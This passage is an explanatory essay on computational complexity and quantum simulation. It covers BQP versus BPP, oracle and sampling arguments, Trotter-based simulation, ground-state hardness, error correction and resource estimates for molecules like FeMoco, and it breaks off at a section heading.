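- PP is like BPP, but without the safe margin of error. The answer is yes if at least half of all the possible random choices lead to yes, even if the majority is a single choice among 2ⁿ. BQP lies inside PP because a program can pick pairs of quantum paths at random and vote according to their signs. The majority then leans very slightly towards the quantum computer's answer.
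- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. PP lies inside it because a program can go through every possible sequence of random choices, reusing the same memory, and count the votes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. A computer with s bits of memory has only 2ˢ possible states, and if it ever returns to an earlier one it will repeat itself forever. Any PSPACE program that finishes must therefore finish within exponential time.

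EPFL lecture notes point out that P and EXP are provably different, so at least one class in the chain must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody knows which.

*BQP not in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy in Relativized Worlds* (2018), a post on a complexity-theory blog, explains why no one has been able to prove that BQP is larger than BPP. Both classes lie between P and PSPACE, so a proof that BQP is larger than BPP would also prove that P and PSPACE differ. Theorists are almost certain that they do differ, meaning that a computer with limited memory can solve more problems if it has unlimited time, but they have no idea how to prove it. The lack of a proof that BQP is larger than BPP is therefore not a reason to think that quantum physics is easy to simulate.

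### Why BQP decides the general question

BQP is defined in terms of quantum computers, but it also describes how hard it is to simulate quantum systems in general. Suppose we are given a Hamiltonian made of local terms, a simple starting state such as a string of zeros and ones, and a length of time. We are told that measuring one particular particle at the end gives 1 with probability either above 2/3 or below 1/3, and we have to decide which. This problem is BQP-complete, which means that it belongs to BQP and that every other problem in BQP can be turned into a case of it in polynomial time.

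The problem belongs to BQP because a quantum computer can divide the time into short steps and apply the terms of the Hamiltonian one after another in each step. Each term involves only a few particles, so it takes only a few gates. In nature all the terms act at once, so applying them in turn introduces an error. The error shrinks as the steps get shorter, and a polynomial number of steps is enough to make it acceptably small.

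Conversely, a program that could simulate every local quantum system could also simulate any quantum circuit. A two-qubit gate is the result of some Hamiltonian acting on the qubits for a fixed time, so running a circuit means letting a physical system evolve while its Hamiltonian changes from one gate to the next. A fixed Hamiltonian can also run the circuit if extra particles serve as a clock. The program could therefore factor a number by simulating a system whose evolution carries out Shor's algorithm.

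So a classical computer can simulate the evolution of every such system in polynomial time if and only if BQP equals BPP. (For this to be strictly true, both classes must include problems with a guaranteed gap like the one above.) If BQP is larger, then some quantum systems are hard for classical computers to simulate, though engineers may have to build such systems. Finding ground states is a different problem, and can be hard even for quantum computers.

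### Factoring

The most familiar reason to think that BQP is larger is Shor's algorithm, which factors a number by finding the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. The power at half the period, 7², leaves remainder 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15.

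For a number with hundreds of digits, the period can also have hundreds of digits, so no computer could list the sequence until it repeats. A quantum computer puts all the exponents into superposition and computes the remainders together. It then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes nearly cancel for all outcomes except those that reveal the period. The whole procedure takes polynomial time.

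The fastest known classical method takes far longer. Trying every possible divisor of an n-digit number takes about 2ⁿ steps, as Aaronson explains in his essay for philosophers. The best proven method replaces the n in the exponent with its square root. The number field sieve replaces it with its cube root, assuming some unproved but plausible conjectures, but the number of steps still grows faster than any polynomial. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that a 2,048-bit number would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. They note that attempts to find an efficient classical method have failed for about fifty years.

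Much of the internet's security depends on factoring being hard, so many capable people have had good reason to look for a fast classical method. Their failure to find one is some evidence that none exists. But classical methods have improved before, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A fast classical method would not contradict any other major conjecture in complexity theory. It would remove this piece of evidence that BQP is larger than BPP, but it would not prove that the two are equal, because factoring isn't known to be as hard as everything else in BQP.

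### Problems with a black box

If theorists restrict how a program may learn about its input, they can prove that quantum computers are faster. In the black-box model, the input is a function, also called an oracle, that the program can query but not inspect. Theorists measure the program's speed by the number of queries it makes.

Bernstein and Vazirani found the first problem of this kind that separates quantum from classical computers, and Daniel Simon soon found one with a larger gap. Simon's problem is to find a hidden string s, given a function that takes strings of n bits. Two different inputs give the same output exactly when flipping the bits where s has a 1 turns one input into the other. For example, if s is 101, then 000 and 101 give the same output, and so do 010 and 111.

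A classical program has to find two inputs with the same output, which takes about √(2ⁿ) queries, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. A quantum program queries all the inputs in superposition and measures the output, which leaves a superposition of two inputs, x and its partner. It then applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit, because measuring the two inputs directly would give one of them at random, which is useless for finding s. The gates make the amplitudes cancel for every string that has an odd number of 1s in the same places as s, so each run gives a random string that has an even number of 1s in common with s. Each run typically rules out half of the remaining candidates, so a little over 100 runs are enough to find s for n = 100.

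Shor built his factoring algorithm on Simon's. But the separation between quantum and classical computers has not been proved for factoring, because the function isn't hidden. A classical program is given the number to factor and may be able to use it in ways nobody has thought of.

A stronger result compares quantum computers with a much larger classical complexity class. NP consists of questions of the form "Is there a solution that passes this quick test?" More complicated questions alternate "there is" with "for every", as in "Is there a smaller circuit that, for every input, gives the same output as this one?" The polynomial hierarchy, or PH, contains all the questions with a fixed number of such alternations. Nobody knows how to solve all the problems in PH efficiently, even with algorithms that make random choices.

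Raz and Tal (2019), in *Oracle Separation of BQP and PH*, found a black-box problem that a quantum computer can solve but the classical methods in PH cannot. The input is two lists of N entries, each +1 or −1. Either all the entries are random, or the second list has a hidden correlation with the Fourier transform of the first. A single query lets a quantum computer tell the two cases apart slightly better than by guessing, with an advantage proportional to 1/log N. Repeating the procedure makes the answer almost certain. The methods in PH correspond to circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers, and the advantage of such circuits is at most about 1/√N, ignoring factors of log N. When N is 2¹⁰⁰, log N is 100 in base 2, while √N is about 10¹⁵.

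Solving a version of the problem with many copies of the input doesn't require a full quantum computer. *IQP circuits for 2-Forrelation* (2026) proves that a restricted type of circuit, in which the order of the gates makes no difference, is enough.

Raz and Tal cite an earlier argument of Aaronson's that separating BQP from PH with an oracle is formal evidence that BQP lies outside PH without one. But different oracles give different answers. If quantum and classical computers can both query a black box that solves the hardest problems in PSPACE, then BQP equals P. Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer (2021), in *The Acrobatics of BQP*, call oracles an imperfect tool and give the example of IP and PSPACE, two classes that theorists proved equal even though some oracles separate them. They add that almost all such surprises come from a single type of algebraic technique. The black-box theorems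 do show that even if BQP equals BPP, no general method can efficiently imitate a quantum program without examining the functions it calls. An efficient classical simulator would have to exploit the details of each problem.

### Sampling

Quantum computers can also produce random strings of bits with probabilities that a classical program seems unable to match. The argument for this is conditional, but the condition is one that most theorists accept. Aaronson and colleagues trace it to work on two restricted quantum devices, one of which sends photons through an optical network. It goes as follows:

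1. Some quantum circuits produce strings whose probabilities are extremely hard to compute. Even estimating them is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, a task known as #P.
2. Suppose a classical program could produce strings with the same probabilities. Its output would be completely determined by the random bits it used, so the probability of each string would be the fraction of random-bit sequences that produce it.
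3. Estimating such a fraction is a problem that PH can handle.
4. PH could then solve #P problems too. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, #P is powerful enough to solve everything in PH, so all the levels of PH above some fixed level would be the same. Theorists say that the hierarchy would collapse.

Most theorists think a collapse is almost as unlikely as P = NP, so they reject the assumption in step 2.

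Step 3 doesn't work for a quantum computer, because a quantum computer's probabilities involve cancellation. Suppose 1,000,001 paths contribute positively to a result and 1,000,000 contribute negatively. Knowing each number to within one percent isn't enough to find the difference, which is 1. A classical program's probabilities involve only positive contributions, so a rough count is good enough.

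In one respect this is better evidence than factoring, because a fast factoring method would surprise cryptographers, but a fast classical sampler of this kind would overturn beliefs about classical computation that have nothing to do with quantum physics. However, the argument applies to exact or nearly exact probabilities. The sampling experiments use noisy devices, and extending the argument to them requires further conjectures. Relative to some oracle, classical computers can approximately match every quantum sampler and yet PH doesn't collapse, so Aaronson and colleagues conclude that any proof for noisy devices would need techniques that go beyond the black-box model.

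The argument also doesn't show that BQP is larger than BPP, because it is about sampling, while those classes contain yes-or-no problems. Lance Fortnow and John Rogers found an oracle relative to which P equals BQP and PH still doesn't collapse.

### What if BQP equals BPP?

If the two classes were equal, classical computers could factor integers in polynomial time, which would in principle break the widely used encryption that depends on factoring being hard. They could also efficiently solve the other number problems that quantum computers solve efficiently, such as discrete logarithms and the related problems on elliptic curves. They could simulate the evolution of any system of locally interacting quantum particles in polynomial time, and quantum computers could offer at most a polynomial speedup on any yes-or-no problem.

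The method might still be too slow to be useful in practice. If it took n²⁰ steps, a 50-qubit simulation would take about 10³⁴ steps, whereas brute force updates about 10¹⁵ amplitudes per gate. As far as anyone knows, equality also would not make it easy to find ground states or solve NP-complete problems.

### Why P versus NP is a different question

P versus NP is the question of whether solutions that are easy to check are also easy to find. It often comes up in arguments about what AI could compute, but many quantum problems don't seem to have easily checkable solutions. If a program predicts that a system of 200 interacting spins will probably end with the first one pointing up, there is generally no known short proof that a classical computer could check. An experimenter could test the prediction on the system itself, as Aaronson notes, but this is not the kind of check that defines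 NP. Whether BQP lies inside NP is an open question.

Whether NP lies inside BQP is also open. A quantum computer can put all 2ⁿ candidate solutions into superposition, but measuring it gives only one, and unless the wrong ones cancel, the result is no better than a random guess. In 1994 Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that a quantum computer needs about √N queries to find one marked item in an unordered list of N. As Aaronson describes the proof, they first ran the search on a list with no marked item, then marked the item it had queried with the lowest total probability. The search needs many queries before this change makes a noticeable difference. Lov Grover soon found an algorithm that reaches the √N limit. With 200 yes-or-no variables there are 2²⁰⁰ candidates, so even Grover's algorithm takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, queries. A faster quantum method for NP-complete problems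 would have to exploit their structure.

A proof that P = NP would still affect the question of quantum simulation. Factoring would become easy for classical computers, because anyone can check a proposed factor by dividing. PH would collapse to P, so the sampling argument would no longer be evidence that classical computers can't match quantum ones. But the proof would not settle whether BQP is larger than P. Aaronson and colleagues constructed an oracle relative to which P equals NP, yet quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem that a polynomial-time classical computer could solve with a #P solver. Black-box arguments alone therefore can't show that P = NP implies efficient classical simulation of quantum systems.

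The reverse inference fails too. With Fortnow and Rogers's oracle, quantum computers have no advantage on yes-or-no problems, but some NP problems remain hard. Aaronson also points out that an efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems isn't known to imply P = NP.

### One fixed molecule

If someone proved that BQP is larger than BPP, a chemist who wants to simulate one particular molecule would learn nothing directly from the proof.

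Hardness in complexity theory is usually worst-case. A problem counts as hard if no method is fast on every input, even if most inputs are easy. In factoring, for example, half of all whole numbers are even, so 2 is a factor. The difficult cases include products of two large primes, which cryptographers use for that reason. Similarly, a proof that BQP is larger than BPP would show that some quantum systems are hard to simulate, but these might be arrangements of spins that carry out a quantum algorithm. The proof would not imply that a molecule in a flask is hard to simulate too.

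The other reason is that the hardness is asymptotic: it describes how the running time grows as the problem gets larger without limit. A particular molecule has a fixed size, so in a formal sense any question about it is trivial, because some program prints the right answer. It may be that nobody knows which program that is, but the definition of P doesn't require anyone to know. Even an exponential method can be fast enough at a fixed size. For example, a simulation that takes 1.1ⁿ steps for n electrons takes about 14,000 steps for 100 electrons.

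Aaronson defends theorists' focus on how difficulty grows rather than on particular problem sizes. When people told him that 40 qubits was the practical limit for classical simulation, he replied that 50 would be only a thousand times harder. Cleverer methods might reach 60 or 70, he wrote, but the problem would still take exponential time. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that simulating 50 qubits shows that quantum computers are pointless. For a chemist whose molecule needs 50 qubits, though, a factor of a thousand can determine whether the calculation is possible.

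In a comment under the same post, Aaronson acknowledges that nobody knows how to connect the rate of a given chemical reaction with general questions such as whether PH collapses.

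## What would a quantum computer make tractable?

A quantum computer can simulate the evolution of any system of locally interacting quantum particles in polynomial time. *Universal Quantum Simulators* (Lloyd 1996) gave the first explicit method, fourteen years after Feynman conjectured that such machines were possible. The method does not extend to arbitrary operations on N qubits, which take about 2²ᴺ numbers to specify and, as Lloyd points out, about as many steps to carry out on either a quantum or a classical computer. Changes in nature are much more restricted because they come from Hamiltonians that are sums of local terms.

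### Lloyd's algorithm

1. Represent each particle by one or a few qubits, and put the qubits into the state that corresponds to the system's starting state.
2. Write the Hamiltonian as a sum of terms, H₁ + H₂ + … , each of which acts on only a few particles.
3. Divide the time to be simulated, t, into r short steps.
4. In each step, apply H₁ alone for a time t/r, then H₂ alone for a time t/r, and so on through all the terms.
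5. After r steps, measure the qubits.

Lloyd compares the method to parallel parking. A car cannot move directly sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways by combining many small movements in the directions it can go.

Applying the terms in turn causes an error whenever their order matters, as it does for rotations. If you turn a book by 90 degrees about a vertical axis and then about a horizontal one, it ends up in a different position than if you make the same turns in the opposite order. If each turn is only one degree, the order hardly matters.

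### The Trotter formula

For a Hamiltonian with two terms, H = A + B, the approximation is

e^(−iHt) ≈ (e^(−iAt/r) e^(−iBt/r))ʳ

Here e^(−iHt) is the operation that carries a state forward by a time t under the Hamiltonian H, in units where ħ = 1. Physicists call this the Trotter formula, or the Lie-Trotter formula. The analysis by Childs, Su and colleagues (2019), in *A Theory of Trotter Error*, leads to this bound:

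error ≤ t² ‖[A, B]‖ / 2r

The commutator [A, B] is AB − BA, the difference between applying the operators in one order and in the other. The bars stand for the norm, the largest factor by which an operator can stretch a list of amplitudes. Each step of length t/r has an error of at most (t/r)² ‖[A, B]‖ / 2, and the errors of r steps add up to at most the bound above. If A and B commute, the commutator is zero and the formula is exact.

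For example, take a single qubit. Let A be X, which swaps the amplitudes of 0 and 1, and let B be Z, which changes the sign of the amplitude of 1. Starting with amplitudes (a, b), applying Z and then X gives (−b, a), while applying X and then Z gives (b, −a). The difference is (−2b, 2a), a vector twice as long as (a, b), so the norm of the commutator is 2. For t = 1, the error is therefore at most 1² × 2 / (2r) = 1/r, so 100 steps keep it within 0.01.

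The qubit is small enough that we can also calculate the true error. The last column gives the probability of measuring 1 if the qubit starts as 0.

| Steps | Bound on the error | Actual error | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.490 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.488 |
| Exact evolution | | 0 | 0.488 |

With more than two terms, the commutators of all the pairs contribute to the bound. In a chain of N particles that interact only with their neighbours, most pairs of terms act on different particles and therefore commute, so only about N pairs contribute. For a fixed accuracy, the number of steps then grows as Nt². Each step takes about N operations, so the total grows as N²t². Doubling the length of the chain therefore quadruples the number of operations, whereas in a brute-force simulation on a classical computer,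 adding a single particle doubles the work.

### Better formulas

The Trotter formula becomes much more accurate if, in each step, the computer applies A for half the time, B for the full time, and A again for the other half. The error then shrinks as 1/r² instead of 1/r. The physicist Masuo Suzuki found how to build formulas of any even order p, whose error shrinks as 1/rᵖ. Ignoring constant factors, an error of one in a million for t = 1 takes a million steps at first order, 1,000 at second order and about 32 at fourth order. But raising the order by two makes each step five times as long, so very high orders aren't worthwhile.

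Other algorithms use extra qubits to build the Hamiltonian into a larger operation. With some of these, the amount of computation grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so each additional correct digit adds a roughly constant amount. Childs and colleagues point out that this exponential improvement in scaling with accuracy rarely makes the whole simulation exponentially faster, because users usually need only a fixed accuracy. It is more useful when the simulation is part of a longer calculation that requires high precision.

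They also found that earlier error bounds for Trotter formulas could be several orders of magnitude too high, which made the method look slower than it was. Their bound, which uses commutators, overestimates the computation needed for a chain of interacting spins by a factor of only about 5. They proved that, in one standard description of electrons in n orbitals, the number of gates grows only slightly faster than n²t. Lloyd's approach is still in use. *Split-Evolution Quantum Phase Estimation for Particle-Conserving Hamiltonians* (2026) estimates the resources needed for an enzyme calculation that uses Trotter steps.

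### What a run returns

Measuring the final state of n qubits yields only n bits and destroys the state, so estimating an average, such as the magnetization of a material, requires repeating the whole simulation many times. Lloyd notes that P repetitions give an accuracy of about 1/√P. One percent accuracy therefore takes about 10,000 runs, and a tenth of a percent takes about a million. Tracking a quantity over 1,000 moments requires a separate set of runs for each moment, or about ten million runs at one percent accuracy.

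The speed of the hardware therefore matters even when the number of steps is small. Preskill's keynote *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), published on Quantum Frontiers, notes that trapped-ion computers are more accurate than superconducting ones but orders of magnitude slower, which limits how often a user can repeat a circuit. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), a plan by US Department of Energy laboratories, puts the expected output of a useful quantum subroutine at only 10 to 1,000 bits, so quantum computers suit questions that are hard to work out but have short answers.

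An energy is an answer of this kind, and a method called phase estimation finds it without averaging over thousands of runs. If a state has a definite energy E, evolution for a time t only turns all its amplitudes through the same angle, Et. The computer makes the evolution depend on some extra qubits, which record the angle, and then reads out the angle with the quantum Fourier transform, as in Shor's algorithm. Finding the energy ten times more precisely takes about ten times as much simulated evolution.

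Phase estimation returns the energy of the ground state only if the ground state is part of the starting state. If the starting state is a superposition of several energy states, each run returns the energy of one of them at random. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the ideal case, the chance of getting the ground state equals the overlap, the squared size of its amplitude in the starting state. Getting the ground state takes two runs on average if the overlap is one half, but a billion if the overlap is one in a billion, which makes the method useless.

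### Finding ground states

Ground states can be hard to find even without quantum mechanics. For example, three magnetic spins at the corners of a triangle can each point up or down. If each pair has lower energy when its spins point in opposite directions, at most two of the three pairs can do so at once. In a large, irregular network of such spins, lowering the energy of one pair often means raising the energy of another, and finding the arrangement with the lowest total energy is NP-hard.

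The quantum version is harder still, as far as anyone knows. The input is a Hamiltonian made of terms that each act on a few qubits, together with two energies, a and b, whose difference shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial in the number of qubits. The problem is to decide whether the ground-state energy is below a or above b, given that one of these is true. Around 1999 Alexei Kitaev proved that this problem is QMA-complete. It is in QMA because a quantum computer could check the energy of a ground state supplied as the proof.

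Kitaev also had to show that every other problem in QMA can take this form. Each of these problems comes with a quantum circuit that checks proofs. He constructed a Hamiltonian whose low-energy states are records of that circuit running, with all its steps in superposition. Separate terms raise the energy if the record starts incorrectly, if a step doesn't follow from the one before, or if the circuit ends by rejecting the proof. The ground-state energy is very low if the circuit accepts some proof and higher if it rejects every proof, so finding that energy answers the original question.

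Others later proved the same result for qubits on a flat grid where only neighbours interact, and even for a single line of particles, if each particle has enough possible states. If a quantum computer could solve all these cases in polynomial time, it could also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and few theorists believe it can. As with BQP, the result concerns the worst cases as systems grow, so it does not imply that any particular molecule is hard.

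### The exact density functional

Density functional theory, or DFT, is the most widely used method for calculating the energies of molecules and materials. It avoids the list of amplitudes by working with the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. The density is a function of three coordinates, whether the system has two electrons or two thousand. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that, in principle, it is enough to determine the ground-state energy:

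E = minimum over all densities n of ( F[n] + ∫ v(x) n(x) dx )

The atomic nuclei enter only through v(x), the potential that attracts the electrons. F is a functional, a rule that takes a whole function and returns a number. It covers the electrons' motion and their repulsion from each other, and it is the same for every molecule and material. Nobody has a practical formula for the exact F, so chemists approximate the difficult part of it.

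Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that a general formula for the density functional F is unlikely to be efficient to compute. They proved that finding the ground-state energy is QMA-hard for electrons that hop around a lattice in a magnetic field that varies from site to site. If a classical computer could compute F efficiently for these electrons, it could find that energy in polynomial time, because the remaining minimization is easy. It could then solve every problem in QMA in polynomial time, which is considered unlikely.

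Therefore, unless QMA problems are easy, no approximate functional that is fast to compute can be accurate for every system. This does not rule out approximations that work well on the molecules chemists care about. The proof uses a lattice with a magnetic field designed to encode a computation, and ordinary molecules have no such field.

### The spectral gap

The spectral gap is the difference between a system's lowest energy and its next lowest. Physicists often ask whether a gap remains as a material becomes infinitely large, because materials with and without a gap behave differently at low temperatures. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every material. This result is stronger than QMA-completeness because it holds even for a computer with unlimited time.

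"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" describes interactions between neighbouring particles on an infinite two-dimensional lattice whose ground state encodes the run of a Turing machine. Whether the lattice has an energy gap above its ground state depends on whether the machine ever stops, which no program can decide in every case.

The particles in the proof have an enormous number of possible states, and nothing suggests that a real material behaves this way. A real piece of material also has a finite number of particles, and a computer can calculate the gap of any finite lattice by brute force, given enough time, so the theorem does not prevent anyone from simulating an experiment on it. The theorem does affect the common practice of simulating small samples of increasing size and extrapolating. In some of the proof's models, the gap looks the same at every size up to some threshold and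 then changes abruptly, and no general method can calculate the threshold.

### Does nature solve these problems?

Ground states are hard to find, and matter often fails to reach them by cooling. When molten glass cools, its atoms get stuck in a disordered arrangement, although a crystal would have a lower energy. Medieval window glass still hasn't crystallized after eight centuries. The soap films in Aaronson's experiment got stuck in the same way within seconds.

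There is also a general argument that some materials do not reach their ground state in a reasonable time, however carefully anyone cools them. It assumes that quantum computers cannot solve QMA-complete problems in polynomial time. If every material, including those with Kitaev's Hamiltonians, reached its ground state in a time that grew only polynomially with its size, a quantum computer could solve such a problem in polynomial time by simulating the cooling and then measuring the energy.

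The argument requires simulating the surroundings that carry away the heat, and Lloyd showed how to include them. The computer only has to reproduce the environment's effect on the system, not the whole environment. Lloyd's method requires the interactions with the environment to be local and the environment's memory to be short. In some cases one extra qubit is enough, because the program can use it as the environment of each particle in turn. He suggested simulating slow cooling to look for ground states.

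We can predict the properties of a piece of glass by simulating how it formed, or by starting from the disordered arrangement its atoms are actually in. Neither approach requires finding the atoms' ground state. More generally, an experiment consists of preparing a system, letting it evolve and measuring it. All three are physical processes, so a quantum computer can simulate them with a polynomial slowdown. Hardness results about ground states therefore do not limit predictions of this kind.

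This also explains why ground states are useful in chemistry. At room temperature, the electrons in most small molecules are in their lowest energy state, because reaching the next one would take much more energy than the surroundings supply. These molecules settle into the ground state quickly, so simulating this process should also find it.

I think the argument is correct about polynomial growth, but it leaves out how long the process takes. An hour of cooling lasts 3.6 × 10¹⁸ femtoseconds. If a quantum computer took one microsecond to simulate each femtosecond, it would need about 114,000 years. Even that speed is far beyond what any planned machine could manage for a large molecule.

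### Preparing the starting state

Everything so far assumes that the computer can start in the right state. Lloyd describes preparing that state as itself a quantum computation, which is practical only if it takes a reasonably small number of steps. His general procedure is to put one qubit into a known state, for example by cooling it, use gates to move disorder from the other qubits into it, then reset it and repeat.

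Spiropulu and Neven argue that preparation should not be an obstacle for natural systems, because nature almost certainly created them efficiently and a quantum computer can efficiently simulate the process that created them. This is plausible in the technical sense of "efficient", which allows a polynomial slowdown. But the process that created an enzyme includes billions of years of evolution on a whole planet, and a simulation that ran polynomially slower than that would not help a chemist.

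A quantum computer can prepare a system's state without simulating the history that produced it. A biochemist who has measured an enzyme's structure can place the atoms at their measured positions and prepare only the electrons. This is practical if a short sequence of gates can turn a simple state into one close enough to the real one. Preparation is easy for some experiments, such as those in which all the spins start out pointing up. For the electrons in a complicated molecule, chemists usually compute an approximate ground state on a classical computer and load it into the quantum computer.

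Koh and colleagues checked published energies for models of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. The energies came from DMRG, a classical method that compresses the quantum state into a tensor network. For one model, the published energy was too high by at least 31.8 thousandths of a hartree, or about 20 kilocalories per mole, whereas chemists aim for an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. The team's own calculations showed that DMRG can settle on a wrong state with higher energy even when it passes strict convergence tests.

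They then calculated how much starting states from the right and wrong solutions overlapped with their best estimate of the ground state. The two overlaps differed by more than ten orders of magnitude. Starting from the worse state, phase estimation would need over ten billion runs on average to find the ground state once, or 19,000 years at one minute per run. The user also couldn't detect the mistake from the results, because each run returns the energy of some state and there is no general way to tell whether a lower-energy state exists.

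Overlap also tends to shrink as systems grow. If a molecule has 100 nearly independent parts and the starting state has an overlap of 0.9 with the right state of each, the total overlap is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Better classical approximations help, and so does starting with an easy Hamiltonian and slowly changing it into the real one. This slow change works if the gap between the lowest two energies stays large enough, but in hard cases the gap can become exponentially small. So the condition holds, at least in principle, for systems that settle quickly in the laboratory, and it fails for the hardest ground states. For a large molecule with many strongly interacting electrons, chemists may have to try the method to find out whether the condition holds.

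### Errors and logical qubits

Existing quantum computers cannot run these algorithms on molecules that are difficult to simulate classically, because their gates make too many errors. Preskill's keynote, published on Quantum Frontiers, gives error rates approaching one in a thousand for two-qubit gates on IBM's and Google's superconducting machines. At one error per thousand gates, a circuit of 5,000 gates would finish without an error less than one percent of the time. Existing machines run thousands of two-qubit gates, but Preskill estimates that a wide range of applications will need billions or trillions.

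The remedy is error correction, which spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits. In the most studied scheme, the surface code, the physical qubits form a flat grid. Some hold the data, and the others repeatedly check whether neighbouring data qubits are consistent, which reveals errors without revealing the logical state. The distance of the code, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit undetected. The standard version uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit.

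If the physical error rate is low enough, a larger distance makes the logical qubit more reliable. Google demonstrated this with a distance-seven logical qubit on 101 physical qubits. According to *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026), the logical qubit's error rate was about 0.143 percent per cycle of checks, and the rate fell by a factor of about 2.14 each time the distance increased by two.

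That factor needs to improve. A calculation lasting several hours, at a million cycles per second, runs for more than 10¹⁰ cycles on hundreds or thousands of logical qubits, so the error rate per cycle has to be about 10⁻¹³ or lower. If each step up from Google's result divided the error rate by 2.14, reaching that level would require a distance of about 69, or 9,500 physical qubits per logical qubit. If each step divided it by 12, a distance of 27 and about 1,460 physical qubits would be enough. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) associates the factor of 12 with the future hardware it assumes.

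Storing a logical qubit is also easier than computing with it. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) reports operations between two distance-three logical qubits with errors of about 3 to 4 percent per cycle, even after the experimenters discarded runs in which a qubit had leaked out of its two working states. *Teleportation of Logical Qubits using Lattice Surgery with Superconducting Circuits* (November 2026) reports the transfer of a state from one distance-three logical qubit to another on a device with 41 physical qubits.

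Larger numbers of logical qubits in the news may refer to qubits whose errors are detected but not corrected. The company QuEra has demonstrated a processor with 48 logical qubits, but *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) points out that its code only detected errors, and the experimenters discarded the affected runs. Discarding runs works for short circuits, but if each step has a one percent chance of a detected error, only about 4 runs in 100,000 survive 1,000 steps.

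### What useful chemistry would take

The usual benchmark is FeMoco, the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers use two simplified models of it, with 54 and 76 electron orbitals, to estimate what a quantum computer would need to calculate the ground-state energy to within about one thousandth of a hartree.

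Low and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimated that the smaller model would need 89,000 physical qubits running for just under a month. Their previous estimate was about 3.2 million qubits for three hours. The new method uses fewer qubits because it packs idle logical qubits more densely and uses circuits that take up less space, but the calculation takes much longer. Both estimates assume the same hardware, with one error per thousand operations and a million cycles per second. With 1.1 million qubits, the calculation would take 1.1 hours.

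Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, estimate a much lower requirement of 6,808 physical qubits for 23.6 hours. They work at Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits, which are designed to make accidental flips between 0 and 1 extremely rare. This leaves mainly one other type of error to correct. The estimate treats the flips as negligible, which requires a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶. At a rate of 10⁻¹¹, it rises to about 12,000 qubits. The figures also cover only a single run of phase estimation, so a poor starting state would multiply the time.

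For the larger model, *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) calculates that a run would need 4.37 million surface-code qubits for 8.71 hours and would have an 8 percent chance of failing. *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026) gives a figure of about 440,000 qubits and accounts for imperfect starting states.

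| Source | Orbitals | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues, fewest qubits | 54 | 89,000 | Under a month |
| Low and colleagues, intermediate | 54 | 200,000 | Under a day |
| Low and colleagues, faster | 54 | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 | 6,808 cat qubits | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 | 7,462 cat qubits | 3.3 days |
| *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits* | 76 | 4.37 million | 8.71 hours |

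These estimates have fallen so quickly that the current ones are unlikely to be final. But they are all for machines that nobody has built, and the lowest ones depend on the most demanding assumptions about hardware.

Bennink and colleagues measure how far quantum computers have to go in logical qubits and "hard" operations, the gates that need the most resources under error correction. They report that the fault-tolerant computations demonstrated so far are tiny. Current analyses suggest that beating the best classical supercomputers might take more than 1,000 logical qubits and billions of hard operations, though the laboratories hope research can reduce this to about 100 logical qubits and hundreds of thousands of operations. Their target for 2028 is a machine with at least 100 logical qubits that can perform 10,000 to 100,000 hard operations, far fewer than the roughly one billion in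 the 4.37-million-qubit estimate.

A working quantum computer would also have to compete with classical computers on price. Kroell and colleagues do not present FeMoco as a case of quantum advantage, because a classical calculation has already estimated the energy of the larger model to about chemical accuracy, though without a formal error bound. Koh and colleagues compared the costs of quantum and classical computation for seven molecular models, using what they consider an optimistic price of $7,000 an hour for a large quantum computer. Classical computation was cheaper for six of them. For the seventh, FeMoco, the cheaper option depended on the classical method and on how they extrapolated its results.

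One of the six is a model of a ruthenium catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into more useful chemicals. The quantum computer would need millions of physical qubits and a day of running time, at a cost of $168,000. The classical calculation took 6.17 days of work for a single processor core, so an ordinary eight-core computer could finish it in less than a day if the work divided evenly among the cores.

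## How hard are real molecules and materials in practice?

The ruthenium calculation finished quickly, although brute force would have been impractical. The model has 64 electrons in 56 orbitals. An orbital is a state that a single electron can occupy, and it holds at most two electrons, with opposite spins. Recording which of the two are present takes two qubits per orbital, so the model takes 112 qubits and has about 5 × 10³³ amplitudes. Koh and colleagues kept only about 7.3 million arrangements of the electrons. Their program started from a few important arrangements, added others that interacted strongly enough with them, and then estimated the effect of everything it had left out. That correction was less than 0.3 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol).

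### Why ordinary matter can be easier than the worst case

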